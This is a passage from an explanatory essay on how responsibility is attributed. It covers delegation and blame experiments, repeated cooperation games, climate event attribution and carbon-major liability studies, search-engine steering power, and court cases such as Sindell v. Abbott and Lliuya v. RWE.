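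Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that divides responsibility according to how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result. Recipients who correctly predicted how people would behave would have put that probability at 39 per cent before anyone acted and 40 per cent after the decision-maker delegated. The delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100 per cent. By this measure, the decision-maker bears about 2 per cent of the responsibility, but received about 25 per cent of the punishment given to the two. Despite this mismatch, the measure predicted punishment better than alternatives based on unequal payoffs or on intentions.

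The die gave the same 40 per cent chance of an unfair result as the delegates did in practice, yet decision-makers who used it lost more than twice as many points as those who relied on a delegate. This suggests that decision-makers could shift more blame to a person than to chance. Part of the difference may arise because recipients could take away only seven points in total, so those who punished a delegate had fewer left to use against the decision-maker.

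The threat of punishment by recipients also raised the share of decision-makers who delegated from 17 to 56 per cent. Under that threat, delegating had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. If people had delegated mainly to feel less responsible, more of them should have done so without the threat. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that delegation protects people from punishment, but it provides little evidence about whether delegation eases their conscience.

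People can shift blame to a delegate even when the delegate has no power to prevent an unfair result. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which the delegate could choose only between two unfair results. Decision-makers escaped some punishment by delegating, and recipients punished the delegates more than when the decision-maker chose directly. Under a but-for test, the delegate is not responsible for the unfairness, because no available choice would have prevented it. When the delegate could only start a random draw between the two unfair results, recipients did not punish the delegate more.

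Delegation can also fail to shift blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let some decision-makers use a spokesperson to announce an unfair allocation. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokespersons' style of delivery. Decision-makers may therefore be protected by delegating the choice but not by delegating only the announcement.

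### Facing the same choice again

Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 people play the delegation game for ten rounds under the same rules. The groups changed each round, so decision-makers could not build a lasting relationship with any particular recipient. Recipients continued to punish mainly the delegate, with no trend over the rounds. The share of decision-makers who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, as they learned to benefit from this pattern of punishment.

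Falk and colleagues added a surprise second round to the charity experiment. Selfish choices increased by less than one percentage point among people deciding alone, but by 12.5 points in groups choosing at the same time. Group members had learned that someone had destroyed the first donation, and those who now thought themselves less likely to be pivotal were more likely to become selfish. In groups that took turns, the share of first choosers who kept the money rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent.

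The second round had the same rules, but it was not independent of the first because the groups stayed together and each member's view of the others carried over.

Repetition can also increase cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó let a random draw determine after each round whether the same pair would play again. People cooperated in about 9 per cent of choices when there was only one round, 27 per cent when the chance of another was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. They cooperated less in games with a known last round than in randomly ended games with the same expected number of rounds.

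Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette combined the data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). Cooperation was more common when further rounds were likely enough to make it worthwhile against someone who would retaliate. But it became very common only when it was a good choice even for a player who doubted that the other would cooperate.

None of this requires a feeling of responsibility. With the payoffs used earlier and a three-quarters chance of another round, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect 12 points from always cooperating and 8 from always defecting. If the chance of another round is only one quarter, the player can expect 4 points from always cooperating and about 5.3 from always defecting. A selfish player could therefore cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

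Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand tested this explanation in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (2014) by also measuring how much money people gave to a stranger when they could expect nothing in return. Generous people cooperated more than others only when self-interest could not sustain cooperation. Long-term self-interest seems to explain most of the cooperation in these repeated games, though a particular player may still have cooperated out of concern for the other player.

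Records of play do not show what an opponent would have done after a different move. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to write down a strategy that would determine their moves. Asking for strategies hardly changed behaviour, and common choices included tit-for-tat and cooperating until the other player defects. An investigator who knows both players' strategies can calculate the effect of changing one player's whole strategy.

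### When earlier choices affect what is left

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave six students €40 each and ten rounds to build up a common fund. In every round, each student could contribute €0, €2 or €4 and then see what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left; otherwise they risked losing all of that money.

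The fund is a state that carries each contribution into later rounds. Someone who gives nothing early leaves the group more to contribute later, and if the shortfall grows large enough, even maximum contributions cannot make it up.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, five reached the target. At 50 per cent only one did, and at 10 per cent none did. Self-interest explains much of this pattern. A student who pays an equal share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If everyone contributes nothing, each student can expect to keep €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The failure of half the groups at the highest risk still needs explaining, because all six students in each group would have gained by reaching the target.

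If the fund ends at €118, then under an act-level comparison every student who gave less than the maximum in any round is responsible for the failure, because another €2 from that student would have saved it. Under a policy-level comparison, the fund might still have failed, because the other students might have responded to a more generous student by giving less.

In *Cooperating with the Future*, Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) studied people whose choices affected later players. Each generation was a group of five who shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If together they took no more than 50, the pool refilled for a new group of five. Otherwise it did not refill, and later generations got nothing.

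The next generation could not reward players for restraint, so players lacked the self-interested reason to cooperate that they have in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many still held back, but a minority took far more than the pool could sustain, and when people chose individually, the pool was almost always destroyed. The researchers also had players vote and gave everyone the median amount. Voting consistently preserved the pool, but only when the result bound everyone.

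Voting can make the pool more likely to survive even if the players feel no more responsible for the future. Suppose each of the five players wants to take 10 with probability 0.7 and 20 otherwise. If they choose separately, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which has a probability of about 17 per cent. If they vote, only three need to want 10, and the probability rises to about 84 per cent. According to Hauser and colleagues, voting also changed people's behaviour by reassuring those who were willing to hold back if others did.

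The failed pools show why a but-for test can disagree with ordinary ideas of fairness. If four players take 10 and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. The player who took 20 could have saved it by taking 10, but each of the others could also have saved it by taking nothing, so all five are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. Holding only the largest taker responsible requires comparing what each player took with a fair share of 10 instead of with nothing.

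## Attribution in climate science, online search and the courts

Climate scientists, competition regulators and judges have to assign responsibility even though nobody can rerun the process with one act changed. They estimate what would have happened otherwise by using a climate model or an experiment on a small part of the system. When they can't make that estimate, they use a legal rule to determine who pays.

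### One extreme event, with and without emissions

To find out how far human emissions caused Europe's 2003 heatwave, a climate scientist first defines the event, for instance as a European summer at least 1.6 °C warmer than normal. She then runs a climate model many times with the emissions and many times without them, and compares how often such a summer occurs. If the yearly probability of such a summer is p<sub>1</sub> with emissions and p<sub>0</sub> without, the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>. Stecher and Baumgärtner's degree of necessity uses the same formula.

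Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, point out that this fraction covers only one of two meanings of "cause". The probability of necessary causation (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the emissions, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is the chance that emissions would have produced the event, given that neither occurred. They are

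PN = 1 − p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>

PS = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>).

Both formulas assume that the weather does not influence the emissions and that emissions never prevent an event that would otherwise have happened. Without the second assumption, which also mattered for the fish kills in the river, the formulas give only lower bounds. The assumption is reasonable for hot summers but would be harder to defend for a storm whose track depends on small differences in the weather.

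For 2003, Hannart and colleagues take a summer this hot to occur once in 1,250 years without emissions and once in 125 years with them. So p<sub>0</sub> is 0.0008 and p<sub>1</sub> is 0.008, which gives

PN = 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9

PS = 1 − 0.992/0.9992 = 0.0072.

Emissions were therefore very probably necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient, since such a summer remained rare even with them. Hannart and colleagues picked both return periods from wide ranges (350 to 2,500 years without emissions and 100 to 1,000 years with them), so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of what happened in 2003.

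A court usually cares about necessity. Suppose someone fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a stranger a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, so PS is close to 0, but the stranger would have been unhurt without it, so PN is close to 1 and the shooter is liable. In a civil case the threshold for PN is 1/2, which is reached once emissions have doubled an event's probability. A government planning for the future also needs PS to know what continued emissions will cause.

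The answer also depends on the period considered. Hannart and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one such heatwave during 200 years of industry, assuming the same risk every year. Both probabilities of causation are then about 0.8. They acknowledge that the constant risk is unrealistic, because the climate warmed over the period. The last row of the table shows how much this can matter in a constructed case where emissions raise the yearly risk to 0.008 only in the last 50 years.

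| Event | Probability without emissions | Probability with emissions | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave in 2003 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| At least one in 200 years, constant risk | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| At least one in 200 years, higher risk only in the last 50 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The first row treats emissions as a one-shot decision, either on or off, followed by one summer. The second treats the years as independent rounds of a stationary repeated decision. The third lets the climate change as emissions accumulate, which removes most of the evidence for sufficiency.

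Hannart and colleagues answer a common objection to event attribution, that every weather event has many causes and so no one can say that emissions caused a particular heatwave. They reply that this assumes a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, a standard that the shooter would not meet either. This answers the objection in principle, but the probabilities are hard to estimate in practice. Scientists can usually run a large climate model only 10 to 100 times, far too few to count events that happen once in 1,250 years. Instead, they fit a curve to the hottest results and estimate the probability from its tail, so the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) addresses this problem and still uses the same probabilities of causation.

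### From one company's emissions to lost income

Event attribution normally treats all human emissions as a single cause, whereas a lawsuit has to name defendants. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much income the world lost because of the extreme heat that individual fossil fuel companies caused. They proceed in three steps:

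1. A simple climate model calculates global temperature from all emissions, then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the company's contribution to warming.
2. Results from 80 simulations with larger climate models translate this difference into a change in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. A statistical relationship between heat and economic growth, estimated from data for 1979 to 2016, converts the extra heat into lost income for 1991 to 2020. It allows for the recovery that usually follows a heatwave within two or three years.

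Chevron's emissions, for example, account for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming in 2020. They cost the world an estimated $1.98 trillion (90 per cent range: $0.79 to $3.57 trillion). The estimate for all 111 companies is $28 trillion (range: $12 to $49 trillion). The losses fall mainly on hot, poor regions, because an extra degree on the hottest days reduces growth much more there than in temperate regions.

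These ranges come from 10,000 calculations, each using a different combination of plausible values for the three steps. Even the 99 per cent ranges for the five largest emitters exclude zero. Estimates for single heatwaves are much less certain. Chevron's estimated share of the damage from the 2010 Russian heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the 90 per cent range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. This is a problem for claimants, because many lawsuits concern a single event. In one complaint that Callahan and Mankin cite, an Oregon county calls the 2021 heatwave "a direct and foreseeable result" of the defendants' decision to sell fossil fuels.

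The result also depends on the year from which emissions are counted. An emitter responsible for 5 per cent of global emissions caused losses of $4.2 trillion if its emissions are counted from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil had its first reported success in projecting warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. All three figures are for damage from 1991 to 2020. The choice of start date depends on the kind of responsibility being assessed, not on physics. A later date suits moral responsibility, which requires that the company could have known of the danger, while causal responsibility includes the earliest emissions.

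Callahan and Mankin's method suits a history-dependent setting, because carbon dioxide accumulates and old emissions keep affecting later temperatures. They remove a company's emissions over its whole history, so their comparison is at the policy level for the climate. But they hold the rest of the oil trade constant, even though other companies would have sold some of what Chevron sold if it had never produced any oil. In this respect, their comparison resembles external regret.

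They reply that the calculation could represent either a world without Chevron or one in which Chevron produced the same fuel and prevented or removed the resulting emissions. The second is a coherent baseline for liability but the wrong one for predicting what closing the company would have achieved. If rivals had replaced 60 per cent of the emissions, closure would have avoided about $0.8 trillion of the $1.98 trillion.

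Most of the emissions in these accounts come from customers who burned the fuel. Customers and producers can both be but-for causes of the same tonne of carbon dioxide, as both factories are in the two-dose lake. One should therefore not add a producer's damages to those of the countries where people burned its fuel. Critics can also object that the estimates leave out the prosperity that fossil fuels made possible. Callahan and Mankin answer that the benefits of a medicine do not excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn of its side effects. Their answer is persuasive for the harm from heat, but an estimate of a company's total effect on human welfare would have to include the benefits too.

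Another difficulty for a claimant is that the relationship between heat and growth is an average over many regions, and a court may want proof of what happened in hers. Callahan and Mankin accept that any one region or year will deviate from the average. Lawyers distinguish between general causation (heat can reduce income) and specific causation (this heat reduced this claimant's income), and the method provides much stronger evidence for the first. Callahan and Mankin point out, however, that some jurisdictions ask only whether specific causation is more likely than not, a lower standard than scientists usually set themselves.

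### Heatwaves and 180 producers

In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) leave out economic losses but cover more events and producers. They started with 226 heatwaves listed in a disaster database for 2000 to 2023 and kept the 213 that passed their statistical tests. The 180 producers include companies and states that sell oil, gas, coal or cement. Together they account for 57 per cent of humanity's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and, by the study's estimate, for 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023.

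For each heatwave, Quilcaille and colleagues fit a probability distribution that shifts towards higher temperatures as the world warms. Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. It made the median heatwave of 2000 to 2009 about 20 times more likely, and the median heatwave of 2010 to 2019 about 200 times more likely. The 180 producers contributed about half of the increase in intensity.

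Estimates of how much hotter climate change made a heatwave are less uncertain than estimates of how much likelier it made one. Climate change made the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States 3.1 °C hotter, with a 95 per cent range of 1.4 to 5.1 °C. It also made the heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely by the central estimate, but only 7 times as likely at the lower end of the range. By the central estimates, 55 of the 213 heatwaves became at least 10,000 times as likely, with a range of 7 to 158 heatwaves. According to Scientific American, the rarity of the most extreme heatwaves also makes estimates for individual producers highly uncertain.

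The sample is also geographically uneven, with only nine of the original 226 heatwaves occurring in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where disaster reporting is poor. The results therefore describe recorded heatwaves, which may not be the ones that did the most harm.

The first half of this method is history-dependent, since warming depends on accumulated emissions. In the second half, the only state is global temperature. Once the scientists know the temperature for a given year, they treat that year's heatwave as a single random draw.

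### Removing, adding or sharing

The chance of an extreme heatwave usually rises faster and faster as the world warms, so an emitter's effect depends on how much others have already emitted. The method of calculating an emitter's share therefore matters, which it would not if each tonne of carbon dioxide did the same damage.

Suppose three equal emitters warm the world, and a heatwave has a yearly probability of 0.01 per cent with none of them, 0.1 per cent with one, 1 per cent with two and 10 per cent with all three. Together they raise the probability by 9.99 percentage points. The table gives the part of this increase attributed to each emitter under four methods.

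| Method | Each emitter's part (percentage points) | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one emitter from the actual world | 9 | 27 |
| Add one emitter to a world without the others | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Average of removing and adding | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Share in proportion to emissions | 3.33 | 9.99 |

Removing an emitter measures its effect in a world the others have already warmed, while adding one measures its effect in a cooler world where heatwaves are still very rare. Dividing the total effect proportionally makes the emitters' shares sum to the total, and here it gives the same result as the Shapley value because the emitters are identical.

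Callahan and Mankin remove one emitter at a time. The choice makes little difference here because losses rise almost linearly, by about $834 billion per additional percentage point of emissions. Their separate estimates for the five largest companies add up to $9.4 trillion, compared with about $9 trillion when all five are removed at once.

Quilcaille and colleagues also remove one producer at a time when they calculate its contribution to global warming. For the probability of a heatwave, they average the effects of removing the producer and adding it, reasoning that the physical contribution should lie between the two. With two emitters, this average is the Shapley value. With three or more, it leaves out the orders in which an emitter joins after some of the others but before the rest, so the contributions may not add up to the total. The researchers therefore checked whether the contributions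 added up to the total probability within its range of uncertainty, and excluded the one heatwave for which they did not.

The averaging affects the study's claim that the emissions of even the smallest producer, a Russian coal company called Elgaugol, would by themselves have made 16 otherwise virtually impossible heatwaves possible. The researchers calculate the factor by which a producer raised a heatwave's probability by dividing the producer's averaged part by the preindustrial probability and adding 1. In the constructed example, this gives a factor of about 455 for each emitter, although one emitter alone would have made the heatwave only 10 times as likely. Most of the 455 comes from adding an emitter's emissions to a world that the other two had already warmed. So the calculation shows that a small producer can matter a great deal on top of everyone else's emissions, but not that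 it could have caused the heatwaves alone.

Sharing responsibility in proportion to cumulative emissions is simpler and requires no climate model. Quilcaille and colleagues consider it a fair approximation for heatwaves, because warming is nearly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide. But it doesn't account for the part of older emissions that oceans and forests have absorbed, and it needs a conversion rate for methane. It could also be less accurate for extreme rainfall, whose probability may depend on warming in a more complicated way.

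Proportional sharing has one great advantage: it can assign responsibility when harm has a threshold and other methods assign none. Removing any one of the six factories on the lake would not have saved the fish for good, and any one alone would not have killed them. Removing, adding and averaging therefore all give every factory zero, while proportional sharing gives each a sixth.

### How far a search engine steers clicks

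Unlike a climate scientist, someone who studies a search engine can run real experiments on small parts of it. *Performative Power* measures a firm's ability to steer people by asking how much it could change their behaviour if it chose the most effective of the actions open to it. In a population U, let z(u) be what person u does now and z<sub>f</sub>(u) what she would do if the firm took action f. *Performative Power* (2022) defines the firm's power as

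P = max<sub>f</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u</sub> E[distance between z(u) and z<sub>f</sub>(u)].

This measures forward-looking responsibility. A search engine that could redirect half of all clicks has great power even if it never redirects any. A regulator who wants to assign backward-looking responsibility must therefore also establish what the engine did.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) based an experiment on the definition. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results in the background while participants search as usual, imitating updates to the search engine's algorithm. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks. They randomised the order because a search engine normally puts the most relevant results first, so they could not tell from ordinary clicks whether people choose the top result for its position or its relevance.

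To gauge the size of such effects, *Performative Power* uses a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second gained 0.0048 clicks per view. The second slot averaged about 0.023 clicks per view, so moving to the first raised clicks by 21 per cent. The effect of any single tested action is a lower bound on the firm's power, because other actions open to the firm may have been more effective.

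The case study in *An engine not a camera* is the European Commission's investigation of Google, which ended in 2017 with a fine of €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price comparison service and demoting its rivals. The Commission cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cuts its clicks by about half. It also reported that after Google demoted certain rivals, their traffic suddenly fell by 85 per cent in Britain and by up to 92 per cent in Germany.

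An experiment that rearranges the results of each search separately treats searches as independent rounds of a stationary repeated decision, but a lasting demotion can change the conditions of later searches. Users may forget the demoted site, and the site may earn less and get worse. Suppose a demotion immediately reduces a site's visits by 20 per cent, and the remainder then falls by 5 per cent every month. After a year the site has lost 57 per cent of its visits, but an experiment that reshuffles the results for each search would still find a loss of 20 per cent. The long-run effect can also be smaller than the short-run one if users learn to look further down the page or the site finds visitors elsewhere. The Commission found that some rivals adapted and won back part of their traffic, though never all of it.

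A defender of the experiment can reply that it was meant to measure the immediate effect of position on clicks, which it isolates better than any before-and-after comparison. The drops that followed Google's demotions include the long-run effects, but also the effects of anything else that changed at the time. A regulator needs the experiment to establish that position affects clicks, and the historical record to estimate what years of demotion did to the market. Keeping one arrangement of results for months for some users but not others would come closer to measuring the policy-level effect. It would still miss most of the damage to a site's business, because the site would keep getting visitors from outside the experiment.

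### When the claimant cannot name the manufacturer

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody can make the comparison. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula. The daughters fell ill many years later, when most could no longer find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

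Sindell therefore could not pass the but-for test against any company. The Supreme Court of California held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would have to prove that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Any company that could not prove this would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

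In a dissent, Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay a woman it had never harmed. The majority answered that a negligent manufacturer, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost of the missing evidence, and that over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. If 1,000 women each suffer damage worth $1 million, a company with 20 per cent of the market pays each of them $200,000, or $200 million in total. It would have paid the same total if the 200 women who took its pills had been able to identify it.

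This answer works because the injuries are independent rounds of a stationary repeated decision. Each daughter's illness came from her own mother's pills, and one company's pills did not make another's more dangerous. A company's market share is used as the probability that it caused a given injury, so over many cases its total liability roughly matches the harm it caused. The answer is weaker if only a few women sue or if market shares varied from town to town.

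Climate damage differs because the companies that contributed are known. Every large emitter contributed a little to every heatwave, so its share of emissions measures its part in the cause, not the probability that it was the cause. Applying market-share liability to emissions therefore needs a separate argument. Callahan and Mankin also warn that some jurisdictions have limited market-share liability and that courts may prefer the traditional but-for test. According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages.

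### A house in Peru and a power company in Germany

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glacier and so increased the danger of a flood. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of the necessary protection equal to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, which he estimated at 0.47 per cent and later at 0.38 per cent.

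A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because it saw no linear chain of causes from one emitter among so many to the danger in Huaraz. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed on the law. It held in May 2025 that a large emitter can in principle be liable under the German law that protects property from interference, even if the property is on another continent. If such an emitter refused to take preventive measures, a court could declare the emitter liable for their cost in proportion to its share of emissions.

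Proportional liability works even where removing any one emitter would make no difference. RWE's main objection was that too many others had contributed for anyone to trace the danger to its power stations. Proportional liability meets this objection because each emitter pays only for its own part, however many others there are. It does not settle how a court should treat a harm that does not rise in proportion to emissions, and the Hamm court never had to decide this.

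Lliuya lost on the facts. The court's expert put the chance of a flood from the lake reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, and concluded that such a flood would be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. The court did not consider this threat concrete enough, so it never decided how far climate change had increased the danger or how much RWE had contributed to it.

The claim concerned future harm, and the setting was history-dependent because old emissions, the state of the glacier and the size of the lake all affect the present risk. Lliuya's side criticised the expert for giving too little weight to climate change, which thaws the frozen rock above the lake and can make it fall into the water. If that is right, an estimate based on past rockfalls is unreliable because the mountain is changing. The court relied on its expert, and its refusal to order prevention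 for a remote danger is defensible. But the choice of 30 years matters here as much as in the climate models, because a longer period raises the chance of at least one flood.

Legislators can adopt proportional sharing without waiting for a court. A 2024 Vermont law requires large fossil fuel companies to pay for the state's climate costs according to their shares of emissions since 1995. The law sets the starting date that Callahan and Mankin leave open.

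### States and the duty to protect the climate

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on states' obligations to each other on climate change. The Court separated three questions that the but-for test treats as one.

It asked first whether a state has breached a duty. The wrongful act is the failure to take appropriate measures to protect the climate, not the emission of greenhouse gases as such. A state might fail in this way through how it regulates companies or licenses fossil fuel production, for example. It can be responsible for this breach without proof that it caused any particular damage.

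The Court held that when many states contribute to the harm, an injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of each one that breached its duties. The Court also considered it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. A state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its emissions alone would have done little harm.

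Once an injured state claims compensation, it must prove causation by showing "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. The Court divided causation into two questions. The first is whether climate change caused the event, which event attribution can help to answer. The second is how far the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. The Court acknowledged that the causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but held that it is not impossible to establish.

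The opinion assumes a history-dependent process, since the harm comes from emissions that accumulated over decades. It assesses a state's conduct as a whole rather than one emission at a time. Its baseline is less demanding than that of Callahan and Mankin, who compare an emitter with one that emitted nothing. If the wrong lies in inadequate measures, the natural comparison is with a state that took adequate ones. Suppose a state produced 5 per cent of global emissions but would have produced 4 per cent had it met its duties. At $834 billion in losses per percentage point, its breach caused about $0.8 trillion of the $4.2 trillion in losses from its total emissions.

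Critics can fairly fault the Court for giving no formula for dividing compensation among states. It left causation to be assessed case by case, which is defensible because the opinion concerned no particular injury. A court that hears an actual claim will have to estimate what the state would have emitted if it had met its duties, which cannot be determined from any climate model.
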